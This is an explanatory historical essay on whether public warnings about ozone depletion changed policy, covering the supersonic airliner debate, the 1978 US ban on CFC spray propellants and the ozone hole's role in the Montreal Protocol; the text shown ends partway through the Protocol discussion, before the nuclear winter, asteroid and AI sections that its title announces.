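# When popular warnings of global catastrophe changed policy: ozone depletion, nuclear winter, asteroid impacts and the lessons for AI

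## What were the three warnings, and how can we tell whether they changed policy?

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, scientists warned the public about three global dangers: industrial gases might destroy part of the ozone layer, smoke from a nuclear war might chill the Earth (nuclear winter), and an asteroid or comet might strike. Each warning began as technical research and reached a mass audience through popularizers, who included scientists, writers, broadcasters and campaigners. Critics said each was exaggerated. Governments agreed binding law on ozone and paid for a search for asteroids, but historians still dispute whether the nuclear winter warning changed any nuclear policy. The three cases are of new interest now that researchers and campaigners are publicly warning about advanced AI.

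### The three hazards

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, the dry, slow-mixing layer of air that starts ten to fifteen kilometres up over much of the globe. Stolarski's *History of the study of atmospheric ozone* explains that it screens the ground from ultraviolet radiation that damages living things. More ultraviolet light causes more skin cancer and, according to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, also harms marine ecosystems and stunts plants. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams because they react with almost nothing. This also means they last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂),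 then passes it to a loose oxygen atom and comes out unchanged (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), so the cycle can start again. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction ties it up. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland first raised the alarm about this mechanism.

A nuclear winter would start when nuclear explosions over cities ignited buildings, fuel, plastics and asphalt, which burn with a black, sooty smoke. Rain would wash low-lying smoke out of the air within days or weeks, but soot absorbs sunlight very well, which heats the sooty air and makes it rise. Smoke that reached the stratosphere would be above the rain and could stay there for years. Less sunlight would then reach the ground, temperatures and rainfall would drop, and harvests could fail even in countries that had not been bombed. The size of the effect depends on quantities nobody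 can measure in advance, such as how much of a city would burn, how sooty the smoke would be and how high it would rise. The first well-known calculation was the TTAPS paper, named after its five authors' initials.

The damage from an impact comes from speed. A rocky object one kilometre wide has a mass of about 1.6 trillion kilograms. At a typical speed of 20 kilometres per second, its kinetic energy, ½mv², is about 3 × 10²⁰ joules, or about 75,000 megatons of TNT, equal to five million Hiroshima bombs. It would dig a crater perhaps ten to twenty kilometres across and devastate the surrounding region. Dust and soot high in the atmosphere could also dim the sun and damage crops around the world, but this is uncertain because one kilometre is close to the size at which experts begin to expect global effects. Global effects are more certain for larger bodies. According to NASA's *How Historic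 Jupiter Comet Impact Led to Planetary Defense* (2019), the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9, which broke into pieces and hit Jupiter, could have caused a global atmospheric disaster had it hit Earth.

In all three cases, most of the worldwide harm would come through the upper atmosphere, and ordinary people had no experience of such harm. They knew of the danger because someone had calculated it and someone, often the same person, had explained it to them.

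### From research to policy

Research that affects government policy usually passes through five steps. Scientists publish a result. Publicity carries it beyond the specialists. Officials start to treat it as a problem they must consider, which is called agenda setting. Someone with authority, such as a legislature, a president or an agency, makes a decision. Then comes implementation, when officials spend the money or stop spending it, and enforce the rule or fail to. The order can vary. Publicity sometimes comes before publication, and a sudden visible event can put a hazard on the agenda without any campaign. A warning can also stall at any step, and many never get past the agenda.

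Only the last two steps involve a policy change, meaning a new law, treaty, budget, programme or official doctrine. Hearings, commissioned studies and changes in how leaders talk do not count.

The American supersonic transport, or SST, shows how easy it is to confuse these. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the federal government to developing a supersonic airliner. In 1969 President Nixon ordered two reviews of the project, and both were unfavourable. One of them, by a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended that the government withdraw its support. Nixon went ahead anyway, as Primack and von Hippel (1974) recount in *The Supersonic Transport*. His transportation secretary promised that the plane would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States, and Nixon pledged that it would not go into production until "all environmental concerns have been thoroughly satisfied".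 Neither the reviews nor the promises reduced the project's funding. The promise about flights over land became policy only when the Federal Aviation Administration later made it a rule.

### Four tests for giving credit

When a policy change follows a campaign, the campaign may have caused it, or the change may have been coming anyway. To tell which, we would need to know what would probably have happened without the campaign. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, but four tests give indirect evidence.

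1. Timing: the publicity came before the decision.
2. Path: one can trace how the message got from the popularizers to the people who decided.
3. Confirmation: participants or documents from the time say that the message mattered.
4. Rival causes: cost, industry interest, diplomacy or chance events do not explain the decision as well.

A message that fails the timing test gets no credit for that decision, however well it does on the other tests, which are matters of degree. Confirmation needs particular care, because campaigners like to claim victories and politicians like to say that they acted on the merits. None of the tests shows whether a warning was true, since a sound warning may change nothing and a mistaken one may change a good deal.

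### The supersonic airliner debate

In March 1971 Congress stopped funding the SST after spending nearly a billion dollars on it. By then, some opponents had warned that the plane's exhaust would thin the ozone layer and cause skin cancer. We can't tell from the timing alone whether this warning influenced the decision.

The dates already make that harder. For most of the 1960s, opponents talked about the sonic boom, the loud shock wave that reaches the ground along a supersonic aircraft's whole route. Ozone came up in May 1970, when Russell Train, chairman of the president's Council on Environmental Quality, told a congressional committee that water vapour from a fleet of 500 supersonic aircraft could destroy some of the ozone at the heights where they flew. According to Bell's history thesis, *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (1974), scientists who met that summer under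 the sponsorship of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tended to discount the danger.

The Senate turned against the plane on 3 December 1970, voting 52 to 41 to remove the $290 million that the administration wanted for the year, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. A compromise with the House extended funding to the end of March 1971. Skin cancer became prominent only that month, when James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, told a House committee that widespread use of the SST would cause 10,000 extra cases a year in the United States. On the night of 17 March Senator William Proxmire, who had fought the project since 1963, repeated the claim, and the administration accused him of trying to create fear, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *House Votes Down SST, 218-204*.

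The next day the House voted to cut off the money, by 217 to 204 according to Voteview, 217 to 203 according to Bell and 218 to 204 according to the Crimson. A second vote that day confirmed the result by 215 to 204. On 24 March the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring funding for two prototypes, which the League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971) puts at $134 million.

The ozone argument that later became famous came too late to influence either vote. On 18 and 19 March, while the House was voting in Washington, the chemist Harold Johnston was at a meeting in Boulder, Colorado, about how a fleet of SSTs would affect the stratosphere. A speaker presented results in which nitrogen oxides from the exhaust had no significant effect. Johnston did a rough calculation on the spot and got an ozone loss of about 50 per cent. The speaker's model had used the wrong rate for one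 reaction. This account comes from a former student in Somorjai's memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, *Harold S. Johnston* (2016). Somorjai says Johnston's paper had a slight effect on plans for the aircraft.

Johnston's warning did come in time for one more Senate vote. In May the House voted to revive the project, and by then newspapers such as the Battle Creek Enquirer were reporting his warning of "blinding and even lethal" ultraviolet rays. On 19 May the Senate rejected the revival by 58 to 37, according to Voteview, a wider margin than in March. Johnston may have changed a few of those votes, but the Senate had already rejected the plane twice without knowing about his calculation.

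Given the timing, Johnston could not have influenced the March decision, but Train and McDonald could have. We can trace only part of the path from them to the votes. An aide to Proxmire told Primack and von Hippel that Train's testimony gave a "stamp of seriousness" to worries that people had dismissed as scare stories, and the hearings supplied most of the information that the news media carried. McDonald's figure went from a House hearing to Proxmire to the press within weeks, but how far it persuaded anyone is less clear. McDonald also studied UFOs, which according to Kurlander led some legislators to question the scientist's reliability. Another atmospheric scientist, William Kellogg, told senators that 10,000 cases a year could equally be put as one person in 20,000, and that someone moving from Washington to Boulder, a mile higher, would lose about as much ozone protection as the SST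 was likely to take away.

The path is much easier to trace for the sonic boom. William Shurcliff, a physicist who ran the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in his spare time from 1967, sent press releases to about 200 newspapers and drew "bang zone" maps that many of them printed. His handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 copies, and the League bought another 10,000 to mail to members of Congress, airline officials and others. Readers also had evidence from Oklahoma City, which the government had subjected to eight booms a day for five months in 1964. More than 15,000 residents complained, and nearly 5,000 filed claims for damage such as broken glass and plaster.

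Unusually good evidence comes from Bell, who wrote to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress in 1974 to ask why they had voted as they did. The replies are patchy and came three years after the vote, but they include the most useful group, members who had supported the plane and then turned against it. Most of them cited cost or said that other kinds of transport should come first. A minority cited the environment. In Bell's chapter on the replies, ozone appears as the concern of one congressman, John Seiberling of Ohio, whom Bell counts among the plane's consistent opponents. Members seem to have explained their own votes by cost and other people's by the environment. Senator Len Jordan of Idaho, for example, switched because of cost but still thought environmental opposition had been critical to the plane's defeat. Supporters on the losing side also tended to blame environmentalists.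 This is a reason to trust what members said about their own votes more than what they said about everyone else's.

Many things other than the warning could explain why Congress withdrew its support. The projected weight of the aircraft had more than doubled since Kennedy's proposal, and the Nobel laureate Paul Samuelson told senators that it was a poor investment. Garwin had testified that one SST taking off would make as much noise as fifty jumbo jets. A Senate speech against the plane that month, printed in the Congressional Record (1971), mentioned the upper atmosphere in a long list of disputed claims and then turned first to jobs. The day before the House vote, according to the Congressional Record, Representative Brooks used a minute of floor time to object that the public would get its money back only if the finished aircraft met certain specifications. Historians disagree on the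 main cause. *The Great Boomdoggle*, a paper based on archives and interviews with activists, argues that the sonic boom was the key, whereas Primack and von Hippel conclude that Congress withdrew its support "mainly on priorities grounds".

The House is harder to explain than the Senate, because it did change its mind in the months when skin cancer entered the debate. In December 1970 it had refused, by 213 to 174, to accept the Senate's cut. By March, an election had also brought in new members, and the argument over economics had grown louder. The House had long decided many amendments by counting members without recording their names, but the March vote was the first successful one against the SST under a new procedure that made each member's choice public. Bell points out that members could no longer quietly vote for the plane while posing as neutral or opposed.

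The skin-cancer warning therefore gets little credit for the cancellation. It reached House members before they voted, but hardly any of them cited it, and the Senate had rejected the plane without it. The broader public campaign over noise, sonic booms and waste has a much stronger claim to credit. It began years before the decision, its effects can be traced, and an aide to Senator Warren Magnuson, one of the plane's chief backers, conceded that the SST had become a national issue that the senator could not turn around. But Bell judges that neither the environmental nor the economic opposition could have stopped the SST alone, and the replies are consistent with that.

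The ozone argument did succeed at an earlier stage, by putting ozone depletion on the political agenda. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* (1989) traces US political concern about ozone depletion to the SST debate. Somorjai credits Johnston with making the first powerful case that human activity could affect ozone worldwide, and with spurring the observation and modelling programmes that followed. When chemists turned to the gas in spray cans a few years later, politicians had already heard that the ozone layer could be damaged and that the damage might cause skin cancer.

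## Did the spray-can scare change buying habits and American law?

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their warning about CFCs in *Nature* in June 1974. No one had observed any damage to the ozone layer at the time. But by 1977, American spray cans were releasing about two fifths less CFCs than in 1973, and in 1978 federal agencies banned most of the remaining use of CFCs in spray cans.

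### The chemistry of the warning

Other researchers, including the British scientist James Lovelock, had already found the two most common CFCs, CFCl₃ and CF₂Cl₂, throughout the lower atmosphere, in amounts roughly equal to all that industry had ever produced. Evidently almost nothing near the ground destroyed them. Molina and Rowland considered what might remove the gases. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and the sea did not seem to absorb much. Living things seemed unlikely to break them down quickly. Sunlight near the ground cannot break them down, because they absorb only short ultraviolet wavelengths that oxygen and ozone higher up filter out. The gases therefore survive until they reach heights of about 20 to 40 kilometres, where that ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom.

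The free chlorine then enters the ozone-destroying cycle, changing from Cl to ClO and back, for a net reaction of O₃ + O → 2O₂. A chlorine atom can leave this cycle temporarily by reacting with methane to form hydrogen chloride, which does not destroy ozone, but a further reaction can free the chlorine again. The destruction stops permanently only when the chlorine drifts back down to the lower atmosphere. By then, according to Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, one atom has destroyed about 10,000 ozone molecules. Nitrogen oxides, the exhaust gases that had worried Harold Johnston in the supersonic airliner debate, destroy ozone through a similar cycle, but Molina and Rowland noted that the slow step is six times faster with chlorine.

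They calculated that the gases would stay in the air for 40 to 150 years. If factories kept producing at the 1972 rate, concentrations would eventually reach 10 to 30 times the existing level. Because the gases take years to rise, the damage would keep growing for some time after production stopped.

The *Nature* paper did not forecast how much ozone would disappear, but it did offer a comparison. An earlier calculation had found that nitrogen oxides from high-flying aircraft would cut ozone by 6 per cent. At 1972 production rates, CFCs would eventually release about as many chlorine atoms as there were nitrogen oxide molecules in that calculation. Explicit percentages followed within months. Michael McElroy of Harvard predicted a loss of 10 per cent within 15 years and 14 per cent by 2000, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin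 Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975).

A federal task force on inadvertent modification of the stratosphere, IMOS (1975), estimated that CFCs had so far destroyed between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the ozone, possibly 2 per cent. Nobody could check such figures against measurements, because ozone varies by about 25 per cent between seasons and its average level drifts too. In the northern hemisphere it seemed to have risen by 5 to 10 per cent between 1955 and 1970 and then fallen by 1 or 2 per cent, probably for natural reasons. The task force judged that ozone would have to stay 5 to 10 per cent below normal for several years before anyone could confidently blame human activity. Even if all releases stopped at that point, ozone would keep falling for about a decade and might need a century to recover.

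### From a journal to a sitcom

Hardly anyone outside the field noticed the *Nature* paper. National coverage came in September 1974, after a press conference at a meeting of the American Chemical Society, as Rowland recalled in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987). Even then, interest came and went. CBS tried to reach Rowland once, and when he called back the next day, the network told him the story was no longer news.

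In November the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a group of environmental lawyers, asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency responsible for dangerous household goods, to ban CFC spray cans immediately. The petition gave reporters a conflict to follow and forced the agency to respond. The case for a ban was sometimes careless. The Environmental Law Reporter's article on the petition described a "sharp decrease" in ozone since 1971, apparently the same small decline that the federal task force attributed to natural causes.

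During the 1974–75 television season, the spray can appeared in *All in the Family*, then one of the most popular comedies in America. Mike tells his wife Gloria that he does not want to bring a child into a world in such bad shape. He picks up her hair spray and calls it a killer because its gases destroy the ozone. Tens of millions of viewers who would never read about atmospheric chemistry could understand his argument. The chemist Ralph Cicerone later said in UCI News that almost everyone had until then thought it preposterous that people with little spray cans could affect the global environment.

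Some of the magazine coverage went much further than the research. Early in 1975 the journalist Drosnin told readers of *New Times* that doomsday might come by 2000, with as much as a third of the ozone layer gone. That was more than twice McElroy's forecast for the same year. The article also put the toll from gases already released at 150,000 skin cancers and 6,000 deaths a year. IMOS's middle estimates imply roughly 8,000 to 18,000 extra cases a year in the United States from past releases, with fewer than 200 deaths. Those figures leave out melanoma, a rarer and deadlier cancer for which the evidence was weaker. Some of the doomsday talk came from Thomas Donahue, head of the atmospheric science department at the University of Michigan, who spoke in the article of "the end of the world". McElroy was warier and said scientists had to be careful to cry wolf at the right time.

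The *New Times* article did reach legislators. In April 1975 a Nevada assemblyman named Vergiels, who wanted the state to ban aerosol containers, gave it to a committee along with other exhibits, which survive in the *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975). One was a May 1974 *Consumer Reports* article about people injured or killed by sprays. Another quoted a paper in *Science* on how "aerosols" affect the climate, but the paper used the word to mean fine particles floating in the air, not spray cans.

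### From petition to ban

The federal government set up the IMOS task force in January 1975. In June, the task force reported that CFCs were "a legitimate cause for concern" and that, unless new evidence removed the concern, it would seem necessary to restrict them to uses that did not release them into the air. But it wanted to wait for the National Academy of Sciences to finish its own assessment. If the Academy agreed, the task force said, regulators should start writing rules, which could take effect by January 1978.

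On 17 June 1975 Sam Johnson, head of SC Johnson, then known as Johnson Wax, announced that the company had removed CFCs from its production lines. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* ranks it as the country's fifth largest maker of aerosol sprays. SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols* reports that the company bought full-page newspaper advertisements and planned new labels telling customers that its cans contained no gases "claimed to harm the ozone layer". The chief executive of another company shouted at Johnson in a meeting that he would ruin the industry. The switch was easier for Johnson Wax than for many rivals because it sold mainly household products. IMOS found that most household sprays already used other propellants and that more than 90 per cent of the CFCs in sprays went into personal products such as hair spray and deodorant.

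Also that June, Oregon became the first state to ban CFC sprays. The law, which survives as Oregon Revised Statutes' *Section 468A.655* (2021), prohibited their sale after 1 March 1977 except for medical use. Oregon's legislators acted before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. Their findings, in Oregon Revised Statutes' *Section 468A.650*, rest on estimates, including one that ozone would fall 13 per cent by 2014 if production kept growing. They also found that inhaling aerosol sprays was itself a significant health hazard.

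In July the Consumer Product Safety Commission turned the NRDC down, saying that there was too little evidence that CFCs harmed the ozone layer.

Early in 1976 Rowland and colleagues realised that chlorine nitrate, a compound that temporarily locks up chlorine, mattered more than they had thought, and predicted ozone losses fell. Science News covered the revision that May in *Rumor and Confusion Follow Ozone Theory Revision* (1976). The same week The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, passed on a London report in *Aerosol danger in doubt* (1976) that even the theory's most active supporters now questioned it. The Academy's committee worked through the revision and reported in September, later than planned. It expected releases at the 1973 rate to eventually destroy between 2 and 20 per cent of the ozone, with a best estimate of 7 per cent. IMOS had given the same figure the year before for releases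 at the 1972 rate.

Accounts of that report differ a good deal. *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012) calls it "devastating in its clear-cut conclusions", which is fair for the chemistry, but the committee was much milder on policy. According to Resources, it thought that some regulation would almost certainly become necessary but saw little harm in waiting up to two years for better measurements. Halving CFC releases in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than a sixth of one per cent, and might cause fewer than five extra deaths a year, more than a century later.

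Rather than wait, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced within a month that they planned to phase out CFC propellants. On 24 November 1976 the safety commission (CPSC) reversed itself and granted an NRDC petition, finding that the propellants appeared to present an unreasonable risk of injury. The three agencies proposed a joint timetable in May 1977 and made it final in March 1978. Companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays by 15 October 1978, stop filling cans with them by 15 December, and stop shipping those cans between states by 15 April 1979.

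The commission's two decisions help separate the effect of publicity from that of science, because publicity alone was not enough to win its support for a ban. In July 1975, when spray cans were in newspapers and on television, it refused a ban for lack of evidence. Sixteen months later, it agreed to pursue the ban that the same group wanted. By then the Academy had reported, and Congress had passed the Toxic Substances Control Act, which gave the EPA broad powers over chemicals and let the commission leave most of the work to the EPA.

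IMOS's earlier promise explains the regulators' hurry better than the Academy's report, which gave them a respectable excuse for two more years of study. Officials had said in 1975 what they would do if the Academy confirmed the danger, and when it did, they carried out the plan. Public alarm may well have helped create IMOS, two months after the NRDC's petition, but its members did not say so. They cautioned that the level of public concern was not always an accurate measure of acceptable risk. There is therefore a good case that the campaign helped put CFCs on the agenda, but a weaker one that it helped bring about the federal rule. The case for its influence is stronger in Oregon, where legislators acted more than a year before the Academy reported, although the evidence does not show what persuaded them.

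### Who stopped using the gas?

CFC emissions from spray cans fell by 41 per cent before the federal ban took effect, from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Shoppers, manufacturers or regulators could have caused the fall.

Americans bought about 3 billion spray cans in 1973. When the agencies proposed their ban in 1977, CPSC put annual sales at 2.4 billion, a drop of a fifth. If the average can still contained as much CFC as in 1973, that drop would have cut CFC use by about 100 million pounds, roughly half of the total fall. The other half came from cans with less CFC or none, mostly because manufacturers changed the propellant. Shoppers would account for a larger share if they gave up hair spray and deodorant faster than furniture polish, since personal products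 contained most of the CFC.

Aerosol sales may have fallen for reasons other than concern about ozone, though. They fell by 5 to 10 per cent in 1974, and most of that year had passed before the story reached the front pages. IMOS could not tell whether the cause was worries about aerosols, a weak economy or a saturated market. People also had other reasons to distrust spray cans. *Consumer Reports* had warned about heart damage from inhaling propellants, and regulators had banned vinyl chloride, another propellant, because it caused cancer. A student consumer group complained that a can might be 95 per cent propellant. DuPont's witness told the Nevada committee that one company, Shaklee, had dropped aerosols because of the health hazards.

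The figures for 1975 are better evidence that the ozone warning had an effect. Worldwide use of CFCs, which had been growing by about 10 per cent a year, fell by about 15 per cent. Resources attributes this to adverse publicity and places the whole decline in the United States, where the publicity was heaviest. Yet 15 per cent of world use was at least 250 million pounds, more than the fall in CFC use in American spray cans over the four years to 1977. If both figures are right, factories must also have been using less CFC in refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam. Buyers of those products had heard much less about ozone, so the recession of 1975 is a likelier cause of that part of the decline.

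The lower price of other propellants made switching attractive but cannot explain its timing, because propane and butane had always cost less than CFCs. IMOS found that makers of insecticide sprays had already adopted such hydrocarbons in about 85 per cent of their products. For other sprays, companies had paid more for CFCs because CFCs do not burn, hardly smell and give a very fine mist. The ozone warning gave these companies a reason to reconsider, and some then found they had been paying too much. SC Johnson says it saved millions of dollars. By 1977 products without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less than equivalents with CFCs.

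Expected regulation must have mattered more as time went on. From June 1975, manufacturers could read in the IMOS report that federal limits might arrive by January 1978. Oregon's deadline was earlier, in March 1977, so a company that sold the same hair spray in every state had good reason to reformulate before then. No survey or company record separates this motive from fear of losing customers, and the same publicity contributed to both.

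*How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) lists consumer boycotts among the things that rescued the ozone layer, though "boycott" is a strong word for what the sales figures show. Some Americans stopped buying sprays, and the ozone warning was probably one of the main reasons in 1975. Many others kept using them and may never have known that the gas had changed. The EPA told shoppers in 1978 that they might not notice any difference in their favourite brands.

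### The industry's reply

Chemical companies and spray makers said the danger was an unproven hypothesis. EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster* quotes a full-page DuPont advertisement from 1975: "Before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed." That April, a DuPont witness in Nevada asked legislators to wait two or three years for research that would be finished by the end of 1977. He promised that DuPont would withdraw the products if the studies showed harm. Rowland answered that the companies had their own hypothesis, that releasing CFCs was safe, and that they had no data to support it.

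The demand for more facts was partly reasonable. Nobody had yet detected chlorine atoms or chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere, and IMOS called this the most crucial missing measurement. The task force also said that a large natural source of stratospheric chlorine would undermine the theory. So it was fair in 1975 to ask whether volcanoes might be such a source, but not to keep claiming without evidence that they were, as *Reflections on another environmental debate* accuses the industry of doing.

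Other objections were weak even then. The atmospheric scientist Harold Schiff complained that the industry denied there was any proof that CFCs reached the stratosphere, but researchers had found one CFC there by the spring of 1975. Demanding an observed loss of ozone before acting was worse, because a detectable loss would already have been large and would have lasted for generations.

The industry's request for delay is more defensible than its critics usually allow. The Academy's committee came to much the same view in 1976, and the industry got the time it wanted, since the first federal deadline fell more than nine months after the date DuPont's witness had named. But the committee's conclusion that delay would do little harm assumed a two-year wait followed by real cuts. It did not show that delay would do little harm if each new uncertainty became a reason for another extension.

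The industry counted more than a million jobs that depended on CFCs. About 778,000 were in refrigeration and air conditioning, which nobody was proposing to shut down, and only 53,000 were in aerosols. Some aerosol workers had reason to worry. A packaging plant in Sparks, Nevada, with about 35 employees told legislators that the state's proposed ban would put it out of business. Nationally, the EPA expected the aerosol industry to lose between $169 million and $267 million a year for four years, and consumers to save between $58 million and $240 million a year.

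Critics also attacked the scientists personally. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* accused Rowland and Molina of being Soviet agents out to destroy capitalism, according to a *New York Times* obituary quoted by the environmental group EDF. EIA, drawing on the same newspaper, says only that the article implied it. Both are much later retellings, so the exact wording is uncertain. The aerosol industry also paid a British professor to tour the United States denouncing the research, until reporters discredited him, according to LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt*, a summary of a book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. Accounts differ on how much this hurt Rowland. UCI News describes an attempt to destroy his reputation, whereas The Vindicator's column *There's science and there's nonsense* makes it sound like little more than one hostile magazine and some pickets in Stockholm.

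### What the ban left alone

The ban covered CFCs only as propellants, so manufacturers could still put them in sprays as solvents or active ingredients, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Asthma inhalers, contraceptive foams, some insecticides and sprays for maintaining aircraft were exempt. The ban also did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and industrial solvents, which together with other minor uses accounted for about 40 per cent of American emissions.

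CFCs were also harder to replace in these uses. A deodorant company could change the gas or sell a roll-on, but taking CFCs out of a refrigerator meant redesigning the machine, and the old alternatives included ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which are poisonous. DuPont estimated that developing a completely new substitute would take up to ten years and cost at least $120 million for each major product. IMOS hoped that mechanics could plug leaks and recycle the gas instead.

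Resources' *Spray cans and ozone depletion* reports that most governments made no attempt to follow the American law. Sweden was due to begin its own ban in June 1979, Canada relied at first on voluntary cuts, and the Netherlands required a label. The United States accounted for about half of world CFC use, and sprays for about 60 per cent of American emissions, so a complete ban on CFC sprays there would have removed only around 30 per cent of the world total.

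The scientific case grew stronger after the ban. A second Academy report in November 1979 raised the predicted ozone loss to 16.5 per cent, and in October 1980 the EPA published plans for wider controls. Those plans drew heavy criticism at hearings in Washington in July 1981.

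## Did the "ozone hole" bring about the Montreal Protocol?

The EPA's 1980 plans for wider CFC controls stalled for several years. The National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16.5 per cent in 1979 to 5–9 per cent in 1982 and 2–4 per cent in 1984. Some members of Congress used the 1982 report to argue against regulation, according to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*. Yet in September 1987 governments signed a treaty to halve CFC production, and in June 1990 they agreed to end it.

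After the lower forecasts but before the treaty, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which newspapers and broadcasters soon called the ozone hole. The report came early enough that public fear of the hole may have helped push governments to act, but they signed the treaty before anyone had proved what caused the hole.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention, which sets no limits on CFCs |
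| 16 May 1985 | *Nature* publishes the paper reporting the Antarctic losses |
| 1 December 1986 | Talks on a binding protocol open in Geneva |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| 30 September 1987 | Scientists who flew through the hole announce their first findings |
| 15 March 1988 | An expert panel concludes that CFCs are the main cause of the hole |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces that it will stop making CFCs |
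| 1 January 1989 | The Protocol enters into force |
| 29 June 1990 | Governments meeting in London agree to phase out CFCs by 2000 |

The hole had no influence on the Vienna Convention, which came eight weeks before the paper reporting it. The Convention committed its members to research and sharing information. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted a worldwide ban on most CFC sprays, while the European Community had wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side was proposing roughly what it had already done at home. They settled for more talks, aiming for a protocol in 1987, so negotiations on binding limits were already planned when the hole was reported.

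### Finding the hole and proving its cause

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin worked for the British Antarctic Survey, which had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since 1957. Ozone is measured in Dobson units, a hundred of which equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure. Halley's October average was about 300 units in the 1960s but below 200 by 1984, a loss of more than a third. Computer models had predicted losses of a few per cent, spread over the globe and many decades away.

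Shigeru Chubachi reported low ozone at Japan's Syowa station in 1984, as *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* notes, but the report attracted little attention. Chubachi had only a short series of measurements, while Farman's team had 27 years of data and named chlorine in the title of their paper. A NASA satellite had also recorded the losses, but its software had flagged such low readings as suspect. When NASA's scientists reexamined the readings, they could map thinning across the whole continent.

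In 1986 and for most of 1987, scientists were considering three explanations for the ozone hole. Chlorine might be destroying the ozone, with help from the thin clouds that form in the Antarctic stratosphere. Winds might be lifting ozone-poor air from below. Or a recent peak in solar activity might have produced nitrogen oxides that attacked the ozone. Measurements from aircraft could tell these apart, because each explanation implied high levels of different gases: nitrous oxide for rising air, nitrogen oxides for solar activity, and chlorine monoxide (ClO) for chlorine.

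In August and September 1987 NASA flew research aircraft into the ozone hole from Punta Arenas in southern Chile. Nitrous oxide and nitrogen oxides were too scarce to support the theories that relied on them, while chlorine monoxide (ClO) was at least a hundred times its normal level. During a flight on 16 September, the day governments adopted the Protocol in Montreal, ClO rose sharply as the aircraft entered the hole, and ozone fell almost in step.

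The hole forms through different chemistry from the cycle that Molina and Rowland had described, because that cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are rare at those heights. In winter a ring of wind called the polar vortex isolates the air over Antarctica, which gets cold enough for clouds to form. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from compounds that do not destroy ozone into forms that sunlight easily splits. When the sun returns in spring, ClO molecules pair up (ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂). Light breaks up the pairs and frees both chlorine atoms, each of which destroys an ozone molecule and becomes ClO again. The net result is 2O₃ → 3O₂. The models had not predicted the hole because they left out the clouds.

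### The case for public alarm

Some of the treaty's supporters say the hole played a central role in bringing it about. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* describes activists, company executives, policymakers and scientists responding to the hole by using the Vienna Convention as the framework for a treaty. The timing fits, since the paper reporting the hole came out nineteen months before the talks opened and more than two years before the signing.

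The hole was also much easier to explain than anything the ozone campaigners had offered before. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar has argued that it gave people a metaphor they could grasp without any chemistry, in which the ozone layer was a shield and dangerous rays were coming through a hole in it. The hole was actually a thinning of the layer, but NASA's coloured satellite maps, with a new set released every spring, made it look like a hole. People could now see the loss on television, whereas before 1985 they had heard forecasts that the experts kept revising.

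The expected harm, skin cancer, was also familiar, and many people knew someone who had had it. Doctors removed a skin cancer from President Reagan's nose in 1985. Writers on the treaty often suggest that this made him more sympathetic to it, which is plausible, but nobody has shown that it influenced the decision.

### What the negotiators relied on

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, gives the strongest evidence against this account. Benedick (2001), in *Science, Policy, and Environment in the 21st Century*, recalls that most scientists at the time regarded the hole as an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. In *Ozone Diplomacy*, he adds that the negotiators set the hole aside and relied on forecasts of worldwide ozone loss. Measurements outside Antarctica did not yet show the predicted thinning or any of the predicted harm.

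Benedick had an interest in presenting the treaty as a triumph of foresight, and the delegates may have been thinking about the hole even though it was not on the agenda. But if they had used it as an argument, opponents could have replied that nobody knew what caused it, so it was safer to rely on the forecasts.

The forecasts had also become more persuasive, for reasons that had little to do with the hole. In 1984 NASA and several other agencies began a joint international review of the science, which appeared in 1986. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone regime, argues that this assessment did more than any single discovery to move the negotiations, because officials on all sides accepted it. Until then, governments could choose whichever national report suited them. The low forecasts had also assumed that CFC emissions would stay level. Emissions were fairly steady from 1975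 to 1984, as falling sales of spray cans offset new uses such as cleaning electronics, but they rose quickly from 1985 to 1987. In April 1987, modellers who met in Würzburg, West Germany, compared their results and found that ozone would still decline under the weaker controls then under discussion.

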